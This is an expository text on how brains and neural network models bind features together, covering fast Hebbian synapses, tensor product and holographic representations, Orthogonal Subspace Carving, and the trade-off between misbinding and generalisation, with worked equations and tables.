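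This spreading takes time. As a monkey traces a curve, V1 activity rises first for the start of the curve and later for its far end. To test whether such late activity matters, Kirchberger and colleagues silenced V1 in mice just after its initial response. The mice could still detect a pattern on a grey background but couldn't distinguish a figure from a textured background. Late V1 activity is therefore necessary for separating a figure from a textured background, although the experiment didn't test whether this activity pairs colours with shapes.

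Attending to one object at a time also creates a need for memory, because an animal comparing two offers must remember the first pairing while it attends to the second.

### Fast changes in synapses

Brief changes in synapses could store those pairings. In Hebbian learning, a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Bocincova, Buschman and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signature of flexible coding in prefrontal cortex*, used a model with 12 feature units, four each for colour, location and context, and four conjunctive units with no permanent preferences. When a red object appears on the left, the conjunctive units inhibit one another until one dominates. Its synapses with "red" and "left" get stronger, and its synapses with inactive features get weaker. Activating "left" later can then reactivate "red" through that unit. The change in the synapses is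 proportional to

(c − β)(f − β)ᵀ

where c and f are the activities of the conjunctive and feature units, and β is their baseline activity.

The same few conjunctive units can store different combinations at different times, so the system doesn't need *n*ᵏ of them. But new pairings overwrite old ones. Suppose a monkey sees red, then blue, then red again at the same location. The blue trial weakens the link between the location and the unit that stored red, so a different unit may store red the next time. The same stimulus would then produce a different pattern of activity.

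Bocincova and colleagues looked for this change in recordings of 584 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys as they remembered arrays of coloured squares. They measured the cosine similarity between the activity on each trial and the activity two trials earlier. The similarity averaged 0.170 when a location had the same colour on all three trials, and 0.161 when a different colour appeared there on the middle trial. They found no significant effect in the frontal eye fields or the lateral intraparietal cortex, but they had fewer neurons from each.

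The difference is small and is only indirect evidence of changes in synapses. Leftover activity from the previous trial could have caused it, but that would also have affected comparisons with much earlier trials, which showed no difference. Adaptation, in which neurons respond differently after recent activity, is harder to rule out. A model with fixed preferences and adaptation fitted the data only slightly worse than one that combined fixed and changing synapses.

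### How these mechanisms differ from orthogonal subspaces

Each mechanism makes predictions that don't follow from an orthogonal-subspace code with fixed directions.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Orthogonal subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated conjunction neurons | Silencing the neurons for one combination removes that pairing and spares the others | Every neuron can contribute to every pairing |
| Synchrony | Shifting spikes by several milliseconds disrupts the pairings | Firing rates are enough to recover the pairings |
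| Enhanced firing rates | Attention has to move between objects to bind each one | A decoder can read the pairings for all objects at once |
| Fast synaptic change | The same object can produce different activity after its features have been in other pairings | The same object produces the same average activity each time |

The difference from conjunction neurons concerns what individual neurons do. At the level of the population, an orthogonal-subspace code is itself a conjunctive code. Suppose an offer of value v moves activity by v·d_L on the left and v·d_R on the right, where d_L and d_R are the two value directions. Let m be the average of these directions and δ half their difference, so that d_L = m + δ and d_R = m − δ. The contribution of the offer's value is then

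- v·m + v·δ on the left
- v·m − v·δ on the right

The v·m part is the same on both sides, as in a factorised code. The sign of the v·δ part depends on the side, so this part is the joint effect of value and position, c(p, v), that breaks the ambiguity in the earlier proof. Swapping the two values changes the total activity by 2(v₁ − v₂)δ, which is zero only if the values are equal or the directions are the same. In the earlier two-neuron example, the neuron that adds the offers carries the m part, and the neuron that subtracts them carries the δ part.

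The δ part can also spread across thousands of neurons, each with its own mixture of preferences, much like the randomly connected units of Matthey and colleagues. A researcher recording one neuron at a time might find few that respond to only one combination, even though a decoder could recover the pairings from the whole population. But spreading the code out doesn't reduce the number of dimensions it needs. If ten locations each have separate orthogonal subspaces for colour, shape and size, and each feature needs ten independent directions, the population needs 300 dimensions, which is also the number of units needed to bind the same features through location.

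## Variable binding with tensor products and related operations

Shared location can't bind the words in a sentence to their roles, so a system that represents "John loves Mary" needs another way to mark John as the subject and Mary as the object.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed that networks of simple units could explain thought without operating on structured symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain how thoughts are put together.

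A network could represent "John loves Mary" with the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. "Mary loves John" would use Mary-subject and John-object instead, so the network could tell the two sentences apart. But the representation can become ambiguous when the network has to represent two facts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active features are John-subject, Mary-object, Bill-subject, Sally-object, loves and hates. The same six would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

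Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerns what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but every native speaker understands both. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. If a network has separate features for John-subject and John-object, only the researcher's labels connect the two, so a network could easily have one without the other.

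Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John contain the same parts in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement. A process that infers P from "P and Q" works whatever P and Q are. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a system with these properties classical. They accepted that a network could implement a classical system, but argued that the symbols would then explain thought and the network would explain only how the brain runs them. They also argued that building networks that happen to be systematic isn't enough, because a theory has to identify the mechanism that makes them systematic.

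In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. One such attempt, the tensor product representation, also began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents each filler as a pattern over one set of units and each role as a pattern over another. A third set has one binding unit for every pair of filler unit and role unit, and the activity of each binding unit is the product of the pair's activities. To represent a whole structure, the network adds up its bindings:

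T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each term frᵀ is a grid of products, with a row for each filler unit and a column for each role unit.

Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| Binding | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John × subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary × object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
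| Mary × subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| John × object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences produce different activity. Simply adding the four patterns for John, Mary, subject and object would give (6, 3) for both.

To find the subject of "John loves Mary", multiply T by the subject vector. Row 1 gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and row 2 gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The result, (2, 4), is John's pattern doubled. Multiplying by the object vector gives (6, 2), which is Mary's pattern doubled. This step is called unbinding, and it works because

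T r₁ = f₁(r₁·r₁) + f₂(r₂·r₁)

The dot product r₂·r₁ is zero when the roles are orthogonal, so the other filler disappears. The doubling comes from r₁·r₁, the squared length of the role vector, which is 2 here.

If the roles are orthogonal, each also has its own subspace. When the four numbers in T are treated as one activity vector, a subject with the pattern (a, b) contributes (a, a, b, b), and an object with the pattern (c, d) contributes (c, −c, d, −d). The dot product of these contributions is ac − ac + bd − bd = 0, whoever the two people are. The subject contributions therefore lie in one plane and the object contributions in an orthogonal plane. In general, the dot product of two bindings is the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles.

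The earlier code for two offers is the simplest case of a tensor product, in which the filler is a single number (the offer's value) and the roles are left and right. A tensor product uses the same filler pattern in every role, so after unbinding, one decoder can recognise John as either subject or object. Orthogonal subspaces alone don't guarantee this, because a brain could arrange the fillers differently in each subspace. Researchers have since looked for tensor product codes in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

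Rapidly changing synapses could store the same grid in place of binding neurons. Smolensky points out that the activities of the binding units add up exactly as the strengths of Hebbian synapses between role units and filler units would.

### When roles overlap

Now suppose the roles have length 1 but aren't orthogonal, with the cosine c of the angle between them. Multiplying T by the first role gives

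T r₁ = f₁ + c f₂

The unwanted term c f₂ is crosstalk. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0.6, 0.8), then c = 0.6 and "John loves Mary" becomes

- row 1: 2.8, 2.4
- row 2: 2.6, 0.8

Unbinding the subject gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John's (1, 2) plus 0.6 times Mary's (3, 1). This is nearer to Mary's pattern than to John's, so a system that chose the nearest name would choose Mary as the subject, even though T pairs John with the subject role.

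As with the two offers, a decoder can remove this crosstalk. Smolensky proves that exact recovery requires only that the roles be linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has a dual vector, whose dot product is 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role in use. For the subject, this is (1, −0.75):

- row 1: 2.8 × 1 + 2.4 × (−0.75) = 1
- row 2: 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 2

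The result is exactly John. The dual vector for the object, (0, 1.25), gives (3, 1), which is Mary. For any two roles of length 1, the formula is

u₁ = (r₁ − c r₂)/(1 − c²)

Dual vectors get longer as the roles become more alike, which amplifies any noise in T. They also depend on all the roles in use, so adding a role can change the vectors needed to read the others. A network can learn the dual vectors if the roles are linearly independent.

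With N role units, at most N roles can be linearly independent. With more roles, some crosstalk is unavoidable, but the memory fails gradually. Smolensky calculated that if role vectors point in random directions, the average size of the overlap between two of them is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 with 100 units. At about 13 bindings, the expected crosstalk, summed without regard to sign, is as large as the correct filler. He considers this estimate pessimistic because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A system with a separate set of units for each role has no such crosstalk, but it can't store anything more once every set is full.

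### The cost of nesting

A tensor product needs one binding unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, that makes 1,000 binding units, the same number as giving each of ten roles its own set of 100 units.

Nesting requires far more units. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", John is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of "knows". Smolensky represents John's position with the product filler × inner role × outer role. If each vector has 100 entries, one role requires 10,000 binding units, two require a million and three require 100 million. If each vector has d entries, k levels of roles require dᵏ⁺¹ units.

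Extra roles are necessary even without nested clauses. If a network uses only the roles of subject, verb and object, it produces the same total for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn described this ambiguity. Smolensky found it in his own scheme when storing pairs of letters, where "ab" and "cd" together give the same total as "ad" and "cb". Multiplying each binding by a vector for its clause removes the ambiguity but multiplies the number of units.

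Smolensky also describes giving every position in a tree structure its own role vector, but this doesn't avoid the growth either. A tree that branches in two at each of k levels has 2ᵏ end positions, and recovering the contents of all of them exactly requires at least 2ᵏ role units.

### Holographic reduced representations

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, published in 1995, avoid this growth by compressing the grid of products into a vector as short as the original filler. The operation is called circular convolution. If f and r each have n entries, entry k of the result is

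(f ⊛ r)ₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ rₖ₋ⱼ

where the positions wrap around, so the one before the first is the last. With three entries numbered 0, 1 and 2, the first entry of the result is f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁. A tensor product would keep all nine products separate, whereas circular convolution adds them up in three groups of three.

A compressed binding is the same length as its filler, so it can serve as a filler in another binding. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) gives the example of parse trees five levels deep. With vectors of 128 entries, a tensor product needs more than 30 billion numbers, while a compressed code needs 128.

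The compression makes unbinding inexact. To retrieve f₁, the system convolves the memory with a rearranged copy of r₁ that approximately reverses the binding. This gives f₁ plus noise, some from the imperfect reversal and some from the other bindings in memory. Another binding adds mostly a scrambled pattern, whereas overlapping roles in a tensor product add a faint copy of the other filler. The system compares the result with a list of known fillers, called a clean-up memory, and chooses the closest match.

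Plate's scheme belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which all keep the memory at a fixed size. Pence and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio at √(d/N) for N bindings and d dimensions, which is about 0.36 for 1,000 bindings in 128 dimensions. When binding can be reversed only approximately, noise also builds up with each level of nesting. Choosing better vectors would hardly help, because the Welch bound implies that 1,000 unit vectors in 128 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.083, and random vectors already achieve about 0.088.

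Some schemes in the family can reverse a single binding exactly. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) describes one that shifts the bits of a binary filler and combines them with the role by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Applying XOR with the role again and reversing the shift returns the original filler. To store several pairs, the system needs a different operation to combine them, because if it used XOR again, swapping two fillers would leave the total unchanged, as in a factorised code.

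### Orthogonal Subspace Carving

Pence and colleagues propose a compromise between tensor products and compressed codes, called Orthogonal Subspace Carving. It stores a filler in four steps:

1. Represent the filler as p separate vectors, each with d entries.
2. Use the names of all its roles, such as "subject" and "sentence 5", to generate k mutually orthogonal directions. Together these are the filler's context.
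3. Remove the part of each filler vector that lies along the context's directions, and rescale what is left to length 1. If the context is the third axis, for example, (3, 4, 5) becomes (3, 4, 0) and then (0.6, 0.8, 0).
4. Multiply the p vectors together to make a tensor with dᵖ entries, and add it to the memory.

Adding roles changes which directions the system removes but not the size of the memory, so deeper nesting needs no extra space. However, the system can't recover the removed information, so it can't work backwards from a role to its filler. To find the subject of a sentence, it has to build the pattern for each candidate in the subject's context and compare it with the memory. This comparison should give a score of about 1 for the correct filler and about 0 for the others. If the fillers are random and independent, crosstalk gives the score a standard deviation of √((N − 1)/dᵖ).

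The method makes each stored pattern orthogonal to its own context, but the subspaces that remain for different contexts can overlap heavily. Different roles therefore don't get orthogonal subspaces, despite the method's name. If k of d directions are removed for each random context, the patterns for one filler in two roles have a cosine of roughly (1 − k/d)ᵖ. With d = 200 and p = 2, removing one direction leaves a cosine of 0.99, while removing 160 reduces it to 0.04. The method must therefore remove a large share of the directions to distinguish John as subject from John as object.

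Pence and colleagues tested the method by storing up to 1,000 fillers, each with its own role, and asking which filler belonged to a given role. The vocabulary was the same size as the set of stored fillers, so every wrong answer was also in memory under another role. They compared the method with 14 vector symbolic codes. The table gives the results for 1,000 fillers, and its last column counts both the memory and the vocabulary.

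| Code | Correct fillers (%) | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Best vector symbolic code, 4,096 dimensions | 13.2 | 4.1 million |
| Best vector symbolic code, 8,100 dimensions | 35.9 | 8.1 million |
| Orthogonal Subspace Carving, d = 200, p = 2 | 99.8 | 0.44 million |

Orthogonal Subspace Carving used a larger memory, of 40,000 numbers, but saved space on the vocabulary because each filler took only 400 numbers. When the memories were the same size, vector symbolic codes could hold slightly more. Much of the saving therefore depends on having to store the vocabulary. A system could instead regenerate random filler vectors from their names, as Orthogonal Subspace Carving does with contexts, but this would require more computation.

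Orthogonal Subspace Carving had a smaller advantage over tensor products. To retrieve 99 per cent of 10,000 fillers correctly, it needed 2.7 million numbers and a tensor product needed 6.9 million. With 50 fillers, both methods needed about the same amount. This comparison used only one role per filler, so it doesn't measure the savings on nested structures that motivated the method.

### Do these schemes answer the challenge or implement symbols?

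Tensor products show that a distributed code can represent the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Units that can represent John as subject and Mary as object can also represent the reverse without new features. The number of units depends on the sizes of the filler and role patterns and on the depth of nesting, not on the number of possible sentences.

Tensor product representations also allow processes that depend on structure. In the worked example with orthogonal roles, flipping the sign of the second number in each row turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same operation swaps the subject and object for any two people, without first extracting their names. Smolensky proves that similar linear operations can remove the first item from a list, or take apart and assemble tree structures.

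Whether a tensor product is classical depends partly on what counts as a part. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a complex symbol to contain its parts literally, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary". In the grid (4, −2; 3, 1), no unit belongs to John alone. But if the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid would have literal parts, with John in the first column and Mary in the second. Smolensky notes that a network whose units only compute weighted sums behaves essentially the same with either set of roles, although damage and learning affect the two versions differently.

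It is harder to explain why minds are always systematic. A network with Smolensky's binding units is systematic because it applies the same multiplication to every filler and role. But Smolensky chose to include those units, and networks in general need not have them. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* judged it generally unclear whether models such as Smolensky's met the challenge without merely implementing a classical system.

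Smolensky wanted more than an implementation of a classical system, because he thought a network that merely ran symbolic programs would be as brittle as the programs themselves. In his scheme, one linear operation can find a word anywhere in a tree, and an overloaded memory fails gradually. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard speed and gradual failure as properties of the hardware, so neither would change their view. By their criteria, a tensor product that carries out symbolic operations exactly is a successful implementation of a classical system.

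Holographic codes are systematic for the same reason as tensor products, but they implement symbols only approximately, and less accurately as structures get deeper. Orthogonal Subspace Carving is further from a classical system because it can check whether John is the subject but can't produce the subject without testing every name on its list. Pence and colleagues argue that this is a minor drawback, since the other schemes also search a list of known fillers to clean up their results. But a tensor product with independent roles doesn't need such a list, so it can return the pattern for a name it has never stored before, which a system that only compares known candidates can't do.

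## How the angle between subspaces sets the two kinds of error

When roles in a tensor product overlap, dual vectors can remove the crosstalk, but they amplify any noise in the memory. The same problem arises when a brain stores two offers in overlapping subspaces. Johnston and colleagues calculated how much the overlap reduces accuracy and how it might benefit the brain. In their theory, subspaces closer to parallel cause more misbinding, but they also help a decoder trained to read value on one side of the screen to read it on the other.

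### Reading two values through noise

Suppose each unit of left value moves the activity one unit along one direction, and each unit of right value moves it one unit along a second direction, at an angle θ to the first. Noise shifts the activity randomly, with standard deviation σ in every direction.

To read the left value without crosstalk, a decoder has to ignore all movement along the right direction. It can use only the part of the left direction that is perpendicular to the right one, and this part has length sin θ. The decoder must divide its reading by sin θ to get the value back on the correct scale, which also divides the noise by sin θ. Each value therefore has an error variance of σ²/sin²θ, and the total for both is

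2σ²/sin²θ

This total is smallest at 90 degrees and grows without limit as the directions approach parallel.

The errors in the two values are also related. When the directions are close together, a decoder that overestimates the left value tends to underestimate the right one. These errors partly cancel in the sum of the two values and add up in the difference:

- variance of the sum = 2σ²/(1 + cos θ)
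- variance of the difference = 2σ²/(1 − cos θ)

The table gives all three variances in units of σ².

| Angle | Total for both values | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60° | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 30° | 8.0 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| 10° | 66.3 | 1.0 | 131.6 |

Overlap makes the sum slightly more accurate and the difference much less accurate. Binding depends on the difference, because swapping two values reverses its sign and leaves the sum unchanged. A monkey that only has to choose the better offer needs only the sign of the difference, so an angle above 90 degrees would work even better. At 120 degrees, the variance of the difference falls to 1.3σ².

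### Linear and nonlinear distance

Johnston and colleagues then simplify value to high or low. This leaves four possible offers (high or low, on the left or right), and the average response to each is a point in activity space.

In a factorised code, these points are the corners of a rectangle. Moving along one edge changes the value, and moving along the other changes the side. The length of the value edge is the linear distance, d_L. (Here d_L is a length. The two value directions are w_left and w_right.)

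In the theory, moving each corner of the rectangle by the same distance m makes the code partly conjunctive. Each corner moves in its own direction, at right angles to the rectangle and to the other three displacements. If any two displacements are drawn from the same point, their ends are √2·m apart by Pythagoras' theorem. This is the nonlinear distance, d_N.

The direction w_left runs from the low left point to the high left point. It combines a step of length d_L along the rectangle with a step of length d_N between the two displacements, so its squared length is d_L² + d_N². The direction w_right has the same length and includes the same step along the rectangle, but its other step is perpendicular to the one on the left. The dot product of the two directions is therefore d_L², and the subspace correlation is

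ρ = d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

If d_N is zero, the directions are parallel and the code is factorised. If d_L is zero, they are orthogonal.

### The chance of misbinding

Suppose one scene has a high offer on the left and a low one on the right, and a second scene swaps these values. The rectangle contributes the same total to both scenes, as in the earlier proof, so the difference between them consists only of the four displacements, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. Since the displacements are perpendicular to each other and each has length m, the scenes are 2m apart, or √2·d_N.

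A maximum likelihood decoder chooses whichever scene is closer to the observed activity. It chooses the wrong one when noise carries the activity more than halfway towards it, a distance of d_N/√2. The chance of this is

P(misbinding) = Φ(−d_N / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(−1) is about 16 per cent and Φ(−2) is about 2.3 per cent.

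This is the chance of choosing the swapped scene when the true scene has a swapped version it could be confused with. If two objects each take a value and a side at random, only a quarter of scenes have one, so the average rate over all scenes is a quarter as high.

A simpler circuit can match the maximum likelihood decoder on this choice. It projects the activity onto w_left and w_right and compares the results. Each projection contains crosstalk from the other offer, but the comparison depends only on the activity along w_left − w_right, the direction that separates the two scenes. A downstream area can therefore identify the side with the better offer without first removing the crosstalk.

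### The chance of a generalisation error

Johnston and colleagues measure generalisation by training a decoder to separate high from low offers on the left, then testing it on the right without retraining. Bernardi and colleagues used this test, called cross-condition generalisation, in a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. If the decoder performs well on the right, value has a similar code on both sides, so an animal could learn what a new stimulus is worth from offers on both sides at once.

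The decoder in the theory places its boundary midway between the average responses to high and low left offers. The distance between these averages is the length of w_left, √(d_L² + d_N²), so each is half that distance from the boundary. The averages for right offers are equally far apart, but the decoder measures them along w_left, where their separation shrinks by a factor of ρ. Each is then only d_L²/(2√(d_L² + d_N²)) from the boundary, and the error rate is

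P(generalisation error) = Φ(−d_L² / (2σ√(d_L² + d_N²)))

This assumes that the decoder uses the exact average responses. With a limited number of training trials, errors in the estimated averages tilt the decoder's boundary. Johnston and colleagues account for this by replacing d_N² with d_N² + ε², where ε reflects the size of these errors.

The nonlinear part also lets a decoder group offers in more ways. A straight boundary through a rectangle can separate high from low or left from right, but not one diagonal pair of offers from the other. Once the nonlinear part displaces the corners, a straight boundary can separate the diagonal pairs too, along the same direction that separates the two swapped scenes. A population that evolved or learned to make such flexible groupings would therefore also bind value to side.

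### A worked case

Let σ = 1 and d_L² + d_N² = 16, so that each value direction is 4 units long. The decoder then makes errors on Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent, of trials on the side where it was trained, no matter how the code divides its signal between d_L and d_N.

| Correlation | Angle | d_L² | d_N² | Misbinding (%) | Generalisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 16 | 0 | 50 | 2.3 |
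| 0.9 | 26° | 14.4 | 1.6 | 19 | 3.6 |
| 0.73 | 43° | 11.7 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 8 | 8 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 16 | 0.2 | 50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, for example, d_N is 2.83. Dividing by √2 gives 2, so misbinding occurs with probability Φ(−2). The generalisation error is Φ(−8/(2 × 4)), or Φ(−1).

The two error rates are equal at a correlation of √3 − 1, or about 0.73, at any noise level σ. At that correlation, halving σ reduces both rates from 7.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, so a population with a strong enough signal can make few errors of either kind. The angle that makes the rates equal is not necessarily the best one, because an animal may lose more from one kind of error than from the other.

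Widening the angle beyond 60 degrees brings little benefit for binding. At 60 degrees, the swapped scene and a scene with the wrong value for one offer are both 4 units from the true scene, so a decoder is equally likely to mistake the true scene for either. At wider angles the swapped scene is farther away, and getting one value wrong becomes the more likely mistake. Going from 60 to 90 degrees reduces misbinding by about 2 percentage points but increases generalisation error by 34 points.

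An error rate of 50 per cent at 90 degrees means that nothing learned on the left transfers to the right. A single decoder can still serve both sides if it is trained on both. In this example, it could measure activity along w_left + w_right and would misread about 8 per cent of single offers, compared with 2.3 per cent for a decoder trained for one side.

### Why the angle alone doesn't predict misbinding

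The probability of misbinding depends on d_N and σ but not on d_L, because the linear part moves the activity by the same amount in both scenes. Strengthening the linear part therefore doesn't affect binding, but it does bring the value directions closer to parallel.

In the case with a correlation of 0.5, raising d_L² from 8 to 72 while keeping d_N² at 8 increases the correlation to 0.9 and narrows the angle from 60 to 26 degrees. Misbinding stays at 2.3 per cent, while the generalisation error falls from 16 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. The population in the table with the same correlation of 0.9 has a misbinding rate of 19 per cent. The new population does better on both measures because its value directions are more than twice as long, which requires larger changes in firing rates.

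The angle between two subspaces determines the misbinding rate only when the length of the value directions and the noise stay fixed. A study that reports only the angle therefore doesn't show how reliably the population binds, and also needs to measure how far apart the swapped scenes are relative to the noise.

A larger d_N makes generalisation worse even if d_L stays the same, because it tilts the trained decoder towards differences that exist only on the trained side. If d_L² stays at 8 and d_N² rises from 8 to 32, misbinding falls to 0.003 per cent, but the generalisation error rises from 16 to 26 per cent.

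### More features and more values

The theory extends to objects with K features that each take n evenly spaced values. Suppose the population has a fixed amount of power, meaning the average squared strength of its response, and divides it into a linear part P_L and a nonlinear part P_N. Then

- d_L = √(12P_L / (K(n² − 1)))
- d_N = √(2P_N)

The linear part divides its power among all the features and fits more values into the same range, so neighbouring values move closer together. Distances in the nonlinear part don't shrink, because each combination has its own direction, but this requires nᴷ directions.

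Extra features also create more possible wrong pairings. For two objects that differ in every feature, there is one wrong pairing if each has two features, three if each has three, and seven if each has four. The total misbinding rate is at most the sum of the probabilities of each wrong pairing.

The table uses σ = 1 and a power of 4 in each part. Its first row is the earlier case with a correlation of 0.5. The generalisation error is for a decoder that must distinguish two neighbouring values.

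| Features | Values per feature | Generalisation error (%) | Misbinding, two objects that differ in every feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 23 | up to 6.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | up to 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 2.3 |

Moving power from one part to the other doesn't bring both error rates back down. With two features of four values each, giving the linear part 7 of the 8 units reduces the generalisation error only to 26 per cent and raises misbinding to 16 per cent. Johnston and colleagues found that both error rates are still low over a range of correlations, but that this range narrows as the number of features or values increases. A brain that has to bind many finely graded features would need a stronger signal, less noise or a more precise choice of angle than a monkey's brain needs to compare two offers.

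### What the formulas assume

In the theory, the response to two objects is the sum of the responses to each. If one object changes the response to the other, for instance because attention strengthens one of the responses, even a factorised code may distinguish the swapped scenes.

The noise is equally strong in every direction, which matters because misbinding depends on noise along w_left − w_right, while generalisation depends on noise along w_left. If the noise were twice as strong along w_left − w_right, the misbinding rate at a correlation of 0.5 would rise from 2.3 to 16 per cent. When Johnston and colleagues apply the theory to recordings, they measure noise along the direction a value decoder uses, so their estimate suits the generalisation formula better than the misbinding formula.

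The four displacements have equal lengths and perpendicular directions. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the lengths are unlikely to be exactly equal. Perpendicular directions are more plausible, since random directions in a large population are nearly orthogonal. But this arrangement can produce only correlations from 0 to 1, and a real population might have a negative correlation. With value directions 4 units long and a correlation of −0.5, the misbinding rate would be only about 0.03 per cent, but a decoder trained on left offers would misjudge about 84 per cent of offers on the right, because it would tend to decode a rise in value as a fall.

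The generalisation formula also requires that moving an offer from left to right doesn't itself shift the activity towards "high" or "low". At a correlation of 0.5, high and low offers on the right lie 1 unit on either side of the boundary that the decoder learned on the left. Suppose that moving any offer to the right also shifts the activity 1 unit in the "high" direction. Low offers then fall exactly on the boundary, where the decoder is wrong half the time, and high offers lie 2 units from it. The average error rises from 16 to 26 per cent, although the angle hasn't changed. Learning a new boundary position for the right side would remove the extra errors.

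### Generalising and telling items apart

A related theory concerns how many items a mind can handle at once. The psychologist George Miller noticed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and that similar limits apply when they identify tones or estimate the number of dots on a screen. He suspected that the similarity was a coincidence. *No Coincidence, George*, a manuscript by Frankland, Webb and colleagues that first appeared in 2021, argues that all these limits come from codes that are good for generalising.

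They consider two properties of such codes, both of which make items harder to tell apart. A compositional code builds each item from reusable features, as a factorised code does. A semantic code represents similar values with similar patterns, so someone who learns that red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange ones. Suppose a system has 1,000 bits to represent 900 items. Codes designed to be as different as possible can differ in about 991 bits. In a compositional code with two features of 500 bits each, two items that share a feature can differ in only about 495. In a semantic code with items spaced evenly along a single dimension, neighbours differ in about one bit.

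In an earlier version of *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen attributed the limits to compositionality. The later version gives similarity a larger role and calls the problem the "curse of generalization".

Frankland and colleagues tested the idea in a model with 256 colours and 256 locations, both arranged in circles. The similarity of two values fell exponentially with the distance between them. In a similarity test, the model chose which of two items was closer to a probe. In an identification test, it received one feature of an item in a set and had to report the item's other feature. The model did best on the similarity test when similarity extended a moderate distance around the circle, and best on the identification test when similarity extended as little as possible. With narrow similarity, the model could transmit up to 8 bits for a set of 256 items, enough to identify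 every item. As similarity widened, the information transmitted fell to at most about 3 bits for every set size, enough to distinguish eight items.

The limit appeared even though the model stored each item's colour and location bound together. The errors resemble the swaps that McMaster and colleagues traced to imprecise memory for the cue. A neural network that bound features by rapid Hebbian learning showed a similar limit. Its recall was almost perfect for three or four coloured squares and declined sharply with more, as it does in people.

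### A formal version of the limit

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into equations in *Bound by Semanticity*. In their simplest model, two stimuli have a similarity of 1 if they are within a certain distance of each other and 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of all stimuli within this distance of a given one, and assume b is the same for every stimulus. The model chooses each item with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe, and guesses if every similarity is 0.

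With two items, the formulas follow from a few cases. In the identification test, the probe is identical to one item, and the other also counts as similar with probability b. The model then has to guess, so its accuracy is

p_I = 1 − b/2

In the similarity test, exactly one of the items counts as similar with probability 2b(1 − b), and the model correctly chooses it. Otherwise it guesses, which gives

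p_S = 1/2 + b − b²

When b is close to zero, the model identifies items perfectly but performs at chance when judging similarity. At b = 0.2, its accuracy is 90 per cent for identification and 66 per cent for similarity. At b = 0.5, both are 75 per cent, and above that both fall.

With n items, identification accuracy becomes

p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

For large n, accuracy is about 1/(nb), because roughly nb items count as similar to the probe and the model picks one of them at random. At b = 0.5, accuracy falls from 75 per cent with two items to 47 per cent with four and 25 per cent with eight. At b = 0.1, it is still 71 per cent with eight items.

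The trade-off between p_S and p_I depends on the similarity rule. Nurisso and colleagues describe it as universal, and under this all-or-nothing rule the same curve applies to any evenly populated set of stimuli. If similarity instead declines linearly with distance around a circle, their formulas allow about 81 per cent accuracy on both tests, compared with 75 per cent under the all-or-nothing rule. The trade-off also depends on the model's inability to compare distant stimuli. With exponential similarity and unlimited precision, a system could approach perfect accuracy on both tests.

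Their experiments support the trade-off in small networks. One network had 50 inputs and ten hidden units. When they trained it to reproduce its inputs, it improved at identification but not at judging similarity. When they trained it to judge similarity on a circle, it improved at both until it reached the predicted limit. After that, identification kept improving while similarity judgements got worse. They also fine-tuned an image-recognition network on photographs of birds. When they gave more weight to judging which species were closely related, the network identified species less accurately.

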